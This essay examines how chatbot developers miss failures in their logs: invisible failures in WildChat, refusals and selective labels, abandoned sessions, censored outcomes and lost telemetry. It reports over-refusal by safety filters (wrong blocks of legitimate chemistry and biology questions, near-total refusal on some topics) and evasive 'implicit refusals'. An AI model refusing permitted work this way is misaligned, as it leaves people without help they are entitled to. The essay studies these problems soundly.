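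The standard can be strict. In an example from the first version, a teacher asks a chatbot for 75 words of directions for someone leading the first meeting of a school's professional learning community, a group of teachers who work together on their teaching. The chatbot writes general directions (welcome everyone, do an icebreaker, agree on some guidelines) and exceeds the word limit. The annotation marks this as a failure, mainly because the chatbot did not ask about the grade, the subject or the group's focus. The teacher might agree, or she might have cut two sentences and gone to her meeting content, in which case she had no complaint for the developer to miss.

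The choice of annotating model can also affect the results. For the first version, Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures into types again with two other models. Opus 4.6 gave much the same results as Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 put far more failures into the mystery category, which they attribute to it being worse at tagging signals.

### Conversations with one message

In 63% of the conversations in the second version, the user sent one message and did not reply to the answer. These conversations cannot contain a complaint about the answer, so any failure in them will almost certainly count as invisible.

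Potts and Sudhof's figures imply that most of the invisible failures come from conversations with a single user message. They concluded otherwise, because half of the failures in longer conversations are invisible too. But if half are invisible, the longer conversations contain as many invisible failures as visible and mixed ones combined. The whole dataset has only 13,189 visible and mixed failures, so the longer conversations contain at most about 13,200 of the 49,368 invisible failures. The other 36,000 or so, at least 73%, come from conversations with a single user message. The same calculation for the first version gives about two thirds.

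The 50% for longer conversations isn't the right figure for all users, though. Complaining takes a second message, which itself makes a conversation longer, so the longer conversations overrepresent users who complain and underrepresent those who leave without a word. If one accepts what the annotators counted as a failure, 79% is a reasonable estimate of the share of failures that leave no trace in the text, but not of the share that users missed.

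The 63% failure rate also seems uncertain even within the second version. If the short conversations contain 36,000 invisible failures, at least 57% of those conversations failed. But when Potts and Sudhof drew a random 2,000 of them for a separate test and annotated the original answers in the same way, they found a failure rate of 41.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large in a sample of 2,000.

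WildChat also has no button ratings, so a user who would have clicked thumbs-down without typing anything counts as giving no sign. This probably matters little, because few people click. Even if one in twenty of the users behind the invisible failures had clicked thumbs-down, the invisible share would have fallen only from 79% to 75%. The other 21% of failures left some overt sign in the text, so a developer who reads the conversations should find many more failures than one who only counts thumbs-down.

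### The same prompts on newer models

To test newer models than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Potts and Sudhof gave the 2,000 single messages to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, but the great majority of the remaining failures still counted as invisible.

The drop in failures is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The annotator, Opus 4.6, graded its own answers along with the others. Potts and Sudhof argue that their method can reliably find failures in WildChat because the annotating models are much more capable than the chatbots they judge. Opus 4.6 had little or no such advantage over models of its own generation and may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

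We can learn very little from the finding that failures remain invisible, because no user saw the new answers or had the chance to object to them. The test can't show how often people notice the mistakes of newer models. They might notice fewer if the remaining mistakes are subtler and better written, or more if they have learned what to look for.

According to the tags behind these results, Sonnet's answers were less likely than the originals to go ahead without asking a needed question (22% against 40%) or to leave the conversation stalled (0.4% against 8%). They were more likely to give the user more than they had asked for (28% against 17%). The malfunction tag also became more common, rising from 30 cases to 69. Both sets of answers respond to the same messages from 2023 and 2024, so this rise can't be due to users coming to expect more of AI, a possibility Potts and Sudhof raise.

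### Complaints come from people who can check

Among the ten most common conversation subjects that Potts and Sudhof recorded, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. They suggest that programmers can often spot a mistake and tend to object to it. Code that doesn't run also gives the user an error message to paste into the chat. This fits the Google programmers' messages, which were negative far more often than positive. It may also help explain why technical help has one of the lowest ratios of Good to Bad on ChatGPT, at 2.7, while small talk and personal matters are above 7.

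Silent mismatches were most closely associated with creative writing, where a story can be readable but not the one the user had in mind. Confidence traps were associated with factual subjects. Users who ask for a fact usually don't know it, so they have trouble noticing when the answer is wrong.

A developer who ranks subjects by the number of complaints will therefore tend to put programming too high on the list of things to fix. Questions such as the translator's will tend to rank too low, because users can't check the answer and may not learn of a mistake for months.

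## What do refusals hide?

When a chatbot refuses a request, the developer has no answer to grade and can't tell whether one would have been good, useless or harmful. Leaving refused requests out makes the system's score too high if it would have answered them worse than the others, and too low if it would have answered them better.

### Scoring higher by answering less

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,600 are legitimate. It correctly refuses the other 400. Version A answers 9,400 of the legitimate requests, 90% of them well, and refuses 200 by mistake. Version B is identical except that it also refuses 900 hard legitimate requests, of which Version A answered 360 well and 540 badly.

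| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests answered | 9,400 | 8,500 |
| Answered well | 8,460 | 8,100 |
| Answered badly | 940 | 400 |
| Quality among answered requests | 90% | 95.3% |
| Share of all legitimate requests served well | 88.1% | 84.4% |

A team that grades only answers, and not refusals, will see quality rise by five points, although 360 people lost a good answer and nobody got a better one.

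Version B may still be the better product. The bottom row counts a refusal and a bad answer as equally useless, but a bad answer can also do harm. B avoids 540 bad answers but gives up 360 good ones, so it is better if a bad answer does more than two thirds as much harm as a good one does good. That is probably true for tax forms, since the translator would rather pay for an accountant than be fined, but probably not for birthday present ideas.

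The score rose because the 900 requests were hard. If B had refused 900 easy requests that A answered well, quality among answered requests would have fallen from 90% to 88.9%. A filter that reacts to alarming words could cause this, for example by refusing a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

### What bail decisions show

Researchers worked out the theory of this problem for courts. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court can learn whether he would turn up for trial, and whether the police would arrest him again, only if the judge releases him. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) credits Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their colleagues with formalising this as the selective labels problem in 2017.

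A program built to replace or assist the judge by predicting who will abscond can learn only from people whom judges released. It therefore estimates how often defendants abscond among those a judge thought safe enough to release, and the records can't show whether its predictions are right for the people judges jailed. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new way of making decisions come from the old way. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy on the observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges jailed would not have reoffended.

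Comparing judges can reveal something about the jailed defendants. Suppose a court assigns 100 defendants at random to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the lenient judge's 30 extra releases can stand in for people whom the strict judge jailed. Those 30 account for 12 extra failures to appear, a rate of 40%, compared with 10% among the strict judge's releases.

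This calculation needs more than random assignment. The judges must affect whether people appear in court only through the decision to release them, so the strict judge can't also be better at frightening people into coming back. The lenient judge must also release everyone the strict one would. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider this second kind of assumption particularly unlikely to hold for human decision makers. One judge may worry about drug charges and another about missed court dates, so that each releases some people the other would detain.

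Without that last assumption, the data give only a range. In the lenient judge's group, 18 people failed to appear and 10 stayed in jail. If all 200 defendants had gone free, the failure rate would have been between 18% and 28%, depending on what those 10 would have done. Rambachan and colleagues use the recorded facts about each person to get much tighter ranges.

A chatbot developer can meet these conditions more easily than a court can. Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off. The developer can randomly assign users to a higher or lower cut-off. The higher cut-off is looser, so it lets through everything the lower one does, and the additional requests it lets through show what the lower one was hiding. Requests that both cut-offs block remain unknown, including those that nobody would want to answer as an experiment.

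### Why weighting cannot recover requests that are always refused

If phone users rarely rate answers, developers can correct for this by giving more weight to the ratings they do leave. The same method can work for refusals. If a chatbot answers one in four questions about medicine doses, developers can count each of those answers four times, provided that the answered questions are like the refused ones. But if the chatbot refuses all of them, weighting can't help because there are no answers to weight.

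Weighting therefore requires every type of case to have some chance of an observed outcome, a condition statisticians call *positivity*. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this condition rarely holds under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A program that learns only from released defendants has to base its predictions about such people on defendants who faced other charges.

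Courts and chatbots tend to fail the requirements for weighting in different ways. Similar defendants often get different decisions, which helps, but judges also act on things that the file doesn't record. Released and jailed defendants with identical files may therefore still differ, a problem Rambachan and colleagues call *unobserved confounding*. A filter reads only text, and the developer can keep all of that text, so its decisions need not have hidden reasons. But a filter with a fixed cut-off usually gives the same result for the same text, so some requests have no chance of an answer. The model's own refusals may vary between attempts, in which case a developer can learn something about borderline requests from the times it did answer.

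De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to fill in missing outcomes. Where experts almost always make the same decision, the researchers treat that decision as correct and use it in place of the outcome. They tried this on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The data include an outcome only if a call worker decided that the referral needed investigation. If the predicted probability of investigation was below 5%, the researchers assumed that the child would not later have needed to leave home. This made little difference to the model's measured performance, because few referrals were so clear-cut. It helped much more in a partly simulated version of the data, where the researchers had made the workers' confident decisions correct.

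Agreement among experienced call workers is some evidence that they are right, but a filter's consistency in blocking a request is no evidence that the request should be blocked. A developer who borrowed this method would be assuming that every request the filter always blocks deserves blocking, when they need to find out whether it does.

### How refusals appear in the records

A team can't count refusals unless it can find them. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes several forms refusals take in the data.

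| What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The model declines in its own words | An ordinary text answer |
| The model does part of the task, or a different task | An ordinary text answer |
| A separate filter blocks the request | A successful response with a refusal code and little or no text |
| A check rejects the input as invalid | An error code |
| Another model answers instead | An ordinary answer, with the other model's name if the company discloses the switch |

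Finding the refusals that a model writes itself requires searching the text for typical phrases. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of how researchers test language models for bias, checked such a search by hand. Of the 67 replies that the search flagged in one set, 63 were refusals. The other four were full answers about North Korea that contained one of the phrases. Few of the flagged replies were mistakes, but the check didn't measure how many refusals the search missed because they used other words. All 63 refusals also came from a single model, Llama 3.1, and other models may phrase theirs differently.

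Partial and evasive answers are harder to find because they may contain no refusal phrase. In the first version of their study of hidden failures, Potts and Sudhof use the term *implicit refusal* for an answer that substitutes other content or ignores an instruction without admitting it. The translator might ask which form to use and get three paragraphs on why taxes matter. Because this is logged as an answer, a careful grader would mark it as a bad one, while an outright refusal of the same question would drop out of the score. A model that evades can therefore score lower than one that refuses, even though neither tells the translator which form to use.

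A team can easily count the requests a filter blocks if it knows where to look. Anthropic warns that these blocks arrive as successful responses, so monitoring based on error rates will miss them. In a batch, a refused request comes back with the status "succeeded", and a team that reads this as a success will overrate the system. The cause of a block may also lie outside the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters on that model also check files, search results and anything else it reads.

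When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, a model from the Opus family usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Companies that build on Fable 5 can set up a similar handover. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response then contains a marker where the second model took over. But for about an hour afterwards, messages in the same conversation may go straight to the second model without a marker, although the record still names the model that answered. A team that files ratings under the model it requested will therefore count ratings of Opus's answers as ratings of Fable 5.

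An undisclosed change is worse, because it looks like an ordinary drop in quality. The website Tech Jacks Solutions, citing other outlets, reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, some safeguards silently made the model less effective on certain requests and gave programmers no signal to log. Two days later, Anthropic replaced them with a visible handover to Opus 4.8. Until then, a programmer who graded the affected answers would have seen some bad ones but could not have known that a safeguard was responsible.

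Independent testers have counted these cases differently. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the second model's answers in Fable 5's scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so on those topics the scores that included the second model's answers mostly measured that model.

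How evaluators count refusals can greatly change the results. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models could identify toxins among biological sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Excluding refusals, instead of counting them as warnings, lowered the share of toxins caught by a factor of about ten, because the models refused mostly when the sequence was a toxin. But counting refusals as catches may be too generous, since a model can refuse without having examined the sequence.

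Potts and Sudhof, who studied failures that developers don't see, also left out refusals. Their first version excluded 28,141 of 196,704 conversations, about one in seven, because the chatbot refused immediately and there was no exchange to analyse. The 18% failure rate in that version covers only the rest. If none of the excluded conversations were failures, the rate for the whole collection would have been about 15%, and if all were, about 30%. The true rate may be closer to 15%, because they say that such refusals generally came from invalid input.

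### How often are refusals wrong?

Anthropic has published refusal rates for filters that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the newest filter flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, compared with 0.38% for the system the company described in early 2025.

The new design probably didn't cause most of that drop. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one.

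The 0.05% covers every query that the filter flagged, rightly or wrongly, so this filter wrongly refused at most 500 queries in a million. The figure does not include refusals by the model itself or by any filter for other topics.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the rate in a *shadow deployment*, which usually means that a filter runs on real traffic without blocking any requests. Because the model can still answer the flagged requests, reviewers can grade answers that a live filter would have prevented and find out how many of its refusals would have been wrong.

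A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate among specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. The questions come from published tests and are presumably harmless, so any flag counts as a mistake. If one query in a thousand came from chemists asking questions like those in GPQA, the filter would wrongly refuse about a quarter of their requests but add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The paper also found that larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink.

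Fable 5's filters are broader and seem to trigger more often. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but nobody outside the company has verified that figure, and Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate with it. The figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain dozens of queries and counts if even one is blocked.

Anthropic's billing rules give some evidence of where its false alarms occur. As of September 2026, it charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, but only in the categories where it says false alarms are rarest, including biology. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks, which implies that it finds more false alarms there.

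It also asks users to report requests that it blocked by mistake. These reports have the same selection bias as thumbs-down clicks. If most people whose legitimate requests are blocked give up or rephrase without reporting the mistake, the filter will look more accurate than it is. People whose requests were rightly blocked may also file reports, which would make it look less accurate.

### People who stop asking

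Even a developer who counts refused requests misses the requests that people have stopped making. Rambachan and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending, where a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it approves the application and the applicant accepts the terms. A chatbot's records likewise depend on what the filter blocks and what users choose to ask.

Version B serves 84.4% of legitimate requests well. Suppose the people behind the 900 hard requests learn that the chatbot won't help and stop asking, while everyone else carries on. B then receives 8,700 legitimate requests and still serves 8,100 of them well, which is 93.1%. Its rate of wrongful refusals falls from 11.5% to 2.3%. The filter hasn't changed, but both figures improve as they would if the developer had fixed it.

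Some people may never ask. On its help page, Anthropic says it doesn't currently recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, because the filters block a large fraction of questions in those fields. Biologists who follow this advice avoid being blocked, but the count of wrongful refusals then misses the questions they would have asked.

Users who persist can instead inflate the refusal count. Anthropic tells programmers that a blocked conversation will keep producing refusals until they remove or rephrase the message that caused the block. One user can therefore generate five refusals from a single question, which makes the filter look worse than it is. To separate these effects, a developer would have to count people as well as requests and check whether users who were refused came back.

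### The case for refusing

Success rates also don't measure the main benefit of refusing. Anthropic says it blocks some requests to Fable 5 because the model's abilities could help people carry out large cyberattacks or build biological weapons. If a refusal prevents such an attack, the log doesn't show it. In the example above, both success rates cover only the 9,600 legitimate requests. If version A had given dangerous help in ten of the other 400 cases and version B in none, every number in the table would be the same.

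A team that watches only these rates will tend to loosen its filters too much, because it can see the annoyed customers but not the attacks the filters prevented.

Developers would be just as wrong to count every blocked request as a prevented harm. Without the filter, the model might have refused anyway or given a useless answer, and the person asking might have been a student writing an essay. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the launch safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and notes that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

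How many wrongful refusals are acceptable depends on the harm at stake. Suppose a filter blocks 500 queries in a million, and 499 of them are harmless. Blocking all 500 is easily worth it if answering the other one would have given real help to somebody building a weapon, but not if the answer would only have named the wrong tax form. Handing blocked requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with many of Fable 5's, makes wrongful blocks less harmful, because most of the 499 would probably still get a useful answer.

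## What does an abandoned session mean?

An abandoned session is one that ends without the user saying whether the task was done. A translator who asks a chatbot which form to use may close the window because it gave the right answer, because she has given up on it, or because her client is calling. The log looks the same in all three cases. Developers have to decide how to count these sessions, and their choice can change the reported success rate by tens of percentage points.

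### Three ways to count people who leave

In an invented example, a chatbot satisfies the user in 700 of 1,000 sessions. After the first answer, 60% of the satisfied users and 50% of the dissatisfied users leave without replying. The rest tell the chatbot, correctly, whether the answer helped.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left without a word | 420 | 150 | 570 |
| Said whether it helped | 280 | 150 | 430 |
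| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The true success rate is 70%, but a developer who counts everyone who left as a success gets 850 successes, or 85%. Counting them as failures leaves the 280 satisfied users who spoke up, or 28%. Dropping them from the data leaves 280 successes in 430 sessions, or 65%.

The first rule can only overstate quality, because its only error is to count dissatisfied users who left as successes, and the second can only understate it, because its only error is to count satisfied users who left as failures. A developer could use both rules to report correctly that quality lies between 28% and 85%, but that range is too wide to be much help.

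Excluding users who left gives the closest estimate here because satisfied and dissatisfied users leave at similar rates. The estimate is too low because satisfied users leave slightly more often. If 50% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied users left, the estimate would be 74%, which is too high. If 90% of satisfied users left, as they might when a chatbot mostly answers quick questions, and 50% of dissatisfied users left, the estimate would be 32%.

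To get the right answer, the developer needs to know what share of the leavers were satisfied. In the table it is 420 out of 570, or about three quarters, but this share changes with the quality of the system. If the chatbot satisfied 90% of users and people left at the same rates as before, more than nine in ten leavers would be satisfied. A developer who measured the share on the old version and applied it to the new one would underestimate the improvement.

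### Good abandonment in web search

Search engine developers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. They treated a click on a result as a sign that the results were useful, and a search without a click as a failure. But someone who searches for the weather can read the forecast at the top of the page and leave without clicking.

In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called an abandoned search a *good abandonment* if the results page met the user's need, leaving no reason to click or search again. Working at Google, they drew random samples of abandoned searches from its logs in the United States, Japan and China. They counted a search as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

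The logs didn't record what those users had wanted, so the three researchers judged the searches themselves. They first asked whether an ideal results page could have met the most likely need. It could for a search such as "1 USD in GBP", but not for "free ringtones", where the user wants a download. Including the doubtful cases, such a page could have met the need in 54.8% of abandoned searches on American phones and 31.8% on American PCs. The lowest figure was 19%, for PCs in Japan.

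These figures are upper limits, because pages did not always meet the needs they could have met. Li and colleagues examined the pages Google returned and judged that they clearly or possibly met 70% of such needs on phones and 56% on PCs, or very roughly a third of all abandoned phone searches and a seventh of those on PCs. So counting every abandonment as a failure made Google's results look worse than they were, especially on phones.

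One of the researchers also gave a counterexample to their method. He was watching a team called IUPUI play basketball and searched for the name on his phone. The researchers would have classed this as a search for the university's website, which only a click could satisfy. But he wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he found the answer on the results page.

Searches for local businesses were the largest group of potential good abandonments on PCs in China, but made up less than 3% on phones there. Google often answered these searches badly, and the researchers suggest that phone users may have given up on them after earlier failures. If so, the log of abandoned searches left out some of the users Google had served worst.

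Asking users why they left avoids some of the guesswork. *Leaving So Soon? (2012)* collected users' reasons for abandoning searches, both when they left and in a later survey. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments were unrelated to satisfaction. A rule that classifies everyone who leaves as either satisfied or dissatisfied will therefore misclassify some of them.

### Can software tell which leavers are satisfied?

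Later researchers tried to predict satisfaction from what people did before they left. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues gave 60 people five small tasks, such as finding the latest score of their favourite team. After each task, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as satisfied. Participants were satisfied in 194 of 274 tasks, or 71%.

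The researchers then had to turn ratings of tasks into ratings of single searches. If a user was satisfied with a task, the researchers counted the last search as satisfactory and the earlier ones as failures. If the user was dissatisfied, they counted every search in the task as a failure. They called a search "abandoned" if the user did not click, which includes many searches that the user followed with another one. This makes the share of good abandonments hard to compare with Google's.

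For a second test, the researchers took abandoned searches from the logs of a digital assistant and paid people online to judge them. The judges saw a screenshot of the results and the searches before and after the abandoned one. The first two judges agreed on 73% of cases, with a kappa of 0.46.

Williams and colleagues compared several ways of classifying these searches. One simple rule treats every search without a click as a failure. An "optimistic" rule treats it as a success unless the user rephrased the query. Their best model also uses signs such as how far people swiped and how long an answer stayed on the screen. The table gives the accuracy they report for each method and the share of searches it would count as satisfactory, which is calculated from their error rates.

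| Method | Accuracy, user study | Counted as satisfactory | Accuracy, log sample | Counted as satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of users or judges | | 32% | | 45% |
| Every search a failure | 68% | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Optimistic rule | 61% | 67% | 53% | 81% |
| Best model | 75% | 43% | 68% | 49% |

The optimistic rule is less accurate than calling everything a failure, and it roughly doubles the apparent success rate because many dissatisfied people did not rephrase.

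In the user study, the best model is only seven points more accurate than the crudest rule, but it estimates the success rate far better. For a dashboard, the number of searches a method misjudges matters less than whether the good ones it counts as bad balance the bad ones it counts as good. They don't quite balance here, probably in part because the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of good and bad searches, although bad ones were more common. A developer could adjust for that, but only with some verdicts from the users whose success rate is being estimated.

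The researchers could infer almost nothing about satisfaction from time spent on the page, since somebody who spends a minute there may be reading the answer or looking for it. Time spent with an answer in view was a weak sign of satisfaction, and a lot of swiping was a weak sign of dissatisfaction.

They deliberately left out some information that would have helped, such as whether the page showed a weather forecast. Including such features raised accuracy to 78% in the user study and 70% in the log sample. But if a company used the predictions to improve its search engine, the engine could learn to show everyone a weather forecast, and predicted satisfaction would rise whether or not people wanted one. The chatbot equivalent might be a model that treats long answers as a sign of satisfied users.

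Voice assistants made clicks even less useful. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues report in *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016) that people clicked 0.30 times per results page when talking to a commercial assistant and 0.67 times in ordinary mobile search. In a lab study, a model that used clicks and the wording of requests predicted satisfaction with 71% accuracy. Adding touch and reading behaviour raised this to 81%.

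They also argue that a user's satisfaction with a whole task can't be inferred from individual requests. In their example, a user planning a weekend asks about the weather and then about hotels, until the assistant loses track and she has to repeat herself. She may get a good final answer and still leave annoyed. A developer who judges a session by its final exchange would count hers as a success.

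All these models learned from judgements that people had supplied. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants (2016)* also says that explicit judgements are needed to find out which behaviour goes with satisfaction. The accuracy figures also may not carry over to people asking a chatbot about tax, because they come mostly from young computer scientists in one case and from strangers looking at screenshots in the other.

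### When leaving counts as "resolved"

The rule for counting silence can also determine whether a client pays for a conversation. A company might charge its clients €1 for each conversation its customer-service chatbot resolves. The contract could count a conversation as resolved only when the customer confirms that the problem is gone, or it could count every conversation as resolved unless the customer complains or asks for more help.

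For the 1,000 sessions above, the client pays €280 under the first definition if every satisfied customer who speaks up confirms, and the vendor gets nothing for 420 customers it helped. Under the second definition, the client pays €850, which includes an overpayment of €150 for customers who left with their problem unsolved.

The definitions also give the vendor different incentives. Suppose the vendor hides the button for reaching a human, so that 80% of dissatisfied customers leave silently instead of 50%. Under the second definition, the resolution rate rises from 85% to 94% and the bill rises to €940, though the chatbot still satisfies only 70% of customers. Under the first definition, the vendor earns nothing extra by hiding the button, but it earns more by pestering customers to confirm that their problem was resolved.

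A language model could read each conversation after the customer leaves and decide whether the answer met the request. That would catch many answers that didn't. It could not catch a promised refund that never arrived, because that failure happens outside the conversation. The client would have to contact some of the silent customers to find out how many of them all had their problem solved.

### Outcomes that come after the record ends

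Statisticians call data *censored* when the record stops before the outcome occurs. In a medical trial, a patient who moves abroad after two years is censored, because the researchers know only that she was alive when she left. The translator is censored too, because her session ends after ten minutes and the letter from the tax office comes eight months later.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such data. Its standard methods include censored people in the calculation until they leave, then assume they would have fared like similar people who stayed. This works if leaving is unrelated to the outcome, which is doubtful for chatbots, since people often leave because of how the conversation is going.

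Suppose the first answer fails to solve 100 people's problems. Forty of them leave, and a second answer solves the problem for 30 of the 60 who stay. A standard survival method would estimate that a second answer solves half of all such problems. But if the people who left had the hardest problems, and a second answer would have helped only 4 of them, the true rate is 34%. If they left because they had almost solved their problems, and a second answer would have helped 36 of them, the true rate is 66%. Developers can't tell from the log which case is true, because it contains no second answer for anyone who left.

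Survival methods do work for censoring that occurs because the data were collected on a particular date, since that date is unrelated to how the sessions went. If people take up to a month to come back and complain, yesterday's sessions will have produced few complaints so far, and the newest version of a chatbot will look better than it is. A developer can correct for this by giving every session the same amount of time, for instance by comparing the share of each version's sessions that led to a complaint within seven days.

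The length of the window matters too. A 24-hour limit like the one Google's researchers used would include a user who comes back after dinner to ask the same question again, but not the translator's letter. With a window long enough to include the letter, a team that releases a new model every month would wait too long for results.

### How common are walkaways?

In Potts and Sudhof's study of failures in ChatGPT conversations, the number of walkaways, where the user leaves a failed conversation without explanation, depends heavily on the definition. Walkaways made up 5.9% of failures in the first version of the study but were the most common type in the second. Among conversations with several user messages, their share rose from 6.9% to over 65%.

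The annotation changed between the two versions, so the tenfold rise in walkaways does not mean that people walked away ten times as often. The first version defined its types through combinations of tags, and its tag for abandonment covered both users who gave up after a bad answer and transcripts that broke off in the middle of an answer. The second version instructs the annotating model to look for an unmet goal with no later message from the user and no natural close, because with a walkaway "the absence of a signal IS the signal".

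Every conversation has a last message, and people don't need to say goodbye to a chatbot, so once the annotator has decided that the last answer fell short, most conversations probably meet the rest of the broader definition of a walkaway. That definition may well be better for finding failures, but a developer who tracked the share of walkaways across the change in definition would have mistaken its effect for a crisis.

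Potts and Sudhof suggest that walkaways are so common because failures often lead users to abandon the conversation. That is plausible, but the walkaway category can't confirm it, because none of these users explained why they left and the category excludes people who left satisfied.

Their sample of 2,000 single-message conversations gives a better idea of what leaving means, because it includes both good and bad endings. All of these users left after one answer, so the 41.7% failure rate is also the share who left after a bad answer, if the annotator's judgements are right. That share would have been below 10% with the newer models' answers, if users had still left without replying.

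In the first version, a second annotating model also examined 169 walkaways. It attributed only 1% mainly to a lack of ability and 79% mainly to how the chatbot had behaved, for example by answering when it should have asked for missing details. If the chatbot asked for those details first, users would have a reason to send a second message, so fewer sessions would end after one answer even if the question didn't help.

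### Interrupting an agent and deleting its code

Coding assistants leave more evidence than chatbots do. For example, a programmer may accept suggested code and delete it a week later. With agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the user can also stop the agent halfway through, or take over and finish the job by hand. Programmers rarely click a rating, so it is tempting to use these actions as a substitute.

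An interruption is also a form of censoring, because nobody finds out what the agent would have done next. Suppose users start 100 tasks and interrupt 20. The agent finishes the other 80, and 64 of those turn out well. Dropping the interrupted tasks gives a success rate of 80%, while counting them as failures gives 64%. If the agent would have completed 4 of the 20 interrupted tasks properly, its success rate without interruptions would have been 68%. Dropping the interrupted tasks overstates the agent's success rate because people tend to step in when they see something going wrong.

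But users also interrupt for other reasons. They may remember a requirement they forgot to mention, or see that the agent has already done the part they needed. And they can interrupt only if they are watching. Someone who starts an agent and goes to lunch will not stop it from rewriting the wrong file. If users come to trust an agent and stop checking on it, interruptions will fall even if the agent makes just as many mistakes, and the agent will seem to have improved.

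A programmer may accept code that looks right, then delete it after a test fails. A developer who counts only acceptances would record this as a success, so tracking later deletions can correct the error. But programmers also delete working code, such as when a customer cancels a feature. Developers can allow for this by comparing the assistant's code with code that people wrote by hand in the same files at the same time. If 12% of the assistant's lines and 8% of the handwritten ones are deleted within a month, only the four-point difference suggests a problem with the assistant.

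Even this comparison can miss failures. Wrong code survives if nobody notices the mistake, or if the project is finished and nobody opens the file again. The assistant's developer also needs access to later versions of the file. If the programmer copies the code into another program, the developer has no record of what happens to it there.

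## Which errors never reach the developer's records?

A user who leaves without reporting an error still leaves a conversation that somebody could read. With other errors, the record may never reach the developer, may look like a success, or may be one the developer isn't allowed to open. The table lists five kinds of error that developers miss and who might know about them.

| What happened | What the developer has | Who may know |
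|---|---|---|
| A crash or a lost message kept an event out of the log | Nothing, or a session that stops early | The user |
| The system gave a wrong answer without a technical fault | A normal completed request | An expert, or the user later on |
| Staff may not read the record, or must delete it | Counts and timings at most | The customer |
| The error happened in a customer's or cloud partner's system, or on a downloaded model | A request without an outcome, or nothing | Whoever runs that system |
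| Harm appeared later, somewhere else | A session that looked fine | The person harmed |

One error can belong in several rows. The translator's wrong tax form, for example, looked like a normal completed request in the log and caused harm later.

### Events that never reach the log

Apps usually send their developers automatic messages, called telemetry, about what the user clicked and whether anything broke. An app that crashes may be unable to send anything until the user opens it again, and some users never do. Telemetry can also be lost when a phone loses its connection or a browser closes before sending it. If the lost sessions went worse than the rest, which is likely for crashes, the remaining telemetry makes the system look better than it is.

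Events can also reach a log that nobody connects to the others. A single answer may involve a filter, a search tool and a model that run on different machines and keep separate logs. Rao and colleagues, in their report for the US standards institute NIST, name this fragmented logging as a barrier to checking whether a service runs consistently. They cite a paper on AI agents for the point that messages between machines take time, so nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant. For the translator, the search tool might log that it failed to open the tax office's website while the model logs a fluent answer, so a team that reads only the model's log would see nothing wrong.

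### Counting users to find lost records

In an A/B test, developers can detect some lost records because they know how many users each version should have. Suppose a developer assigns users to the old or new version with equal probability, and the log contains 502,000 users on the old version and 498,000 on the new one. With a million users, the standard error of each count is √(1,000,000 × ½ × ½), or 500. Each count is therefore four standard errors from the expected 500,000. Chance alone produces a gap that large about once in 16,000 tests, so something else is probably adding or removing users.

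This is a *sample ratio mismatch*. Detecting one requires the number of users as well as the ratio, because a split of 502 to 498 among 1,000 users has the same ratio and is ordinary. Microsoft's testing platform flags a split when chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 tests. For a million users, the threshold is a group about 1,740 users above or below half.

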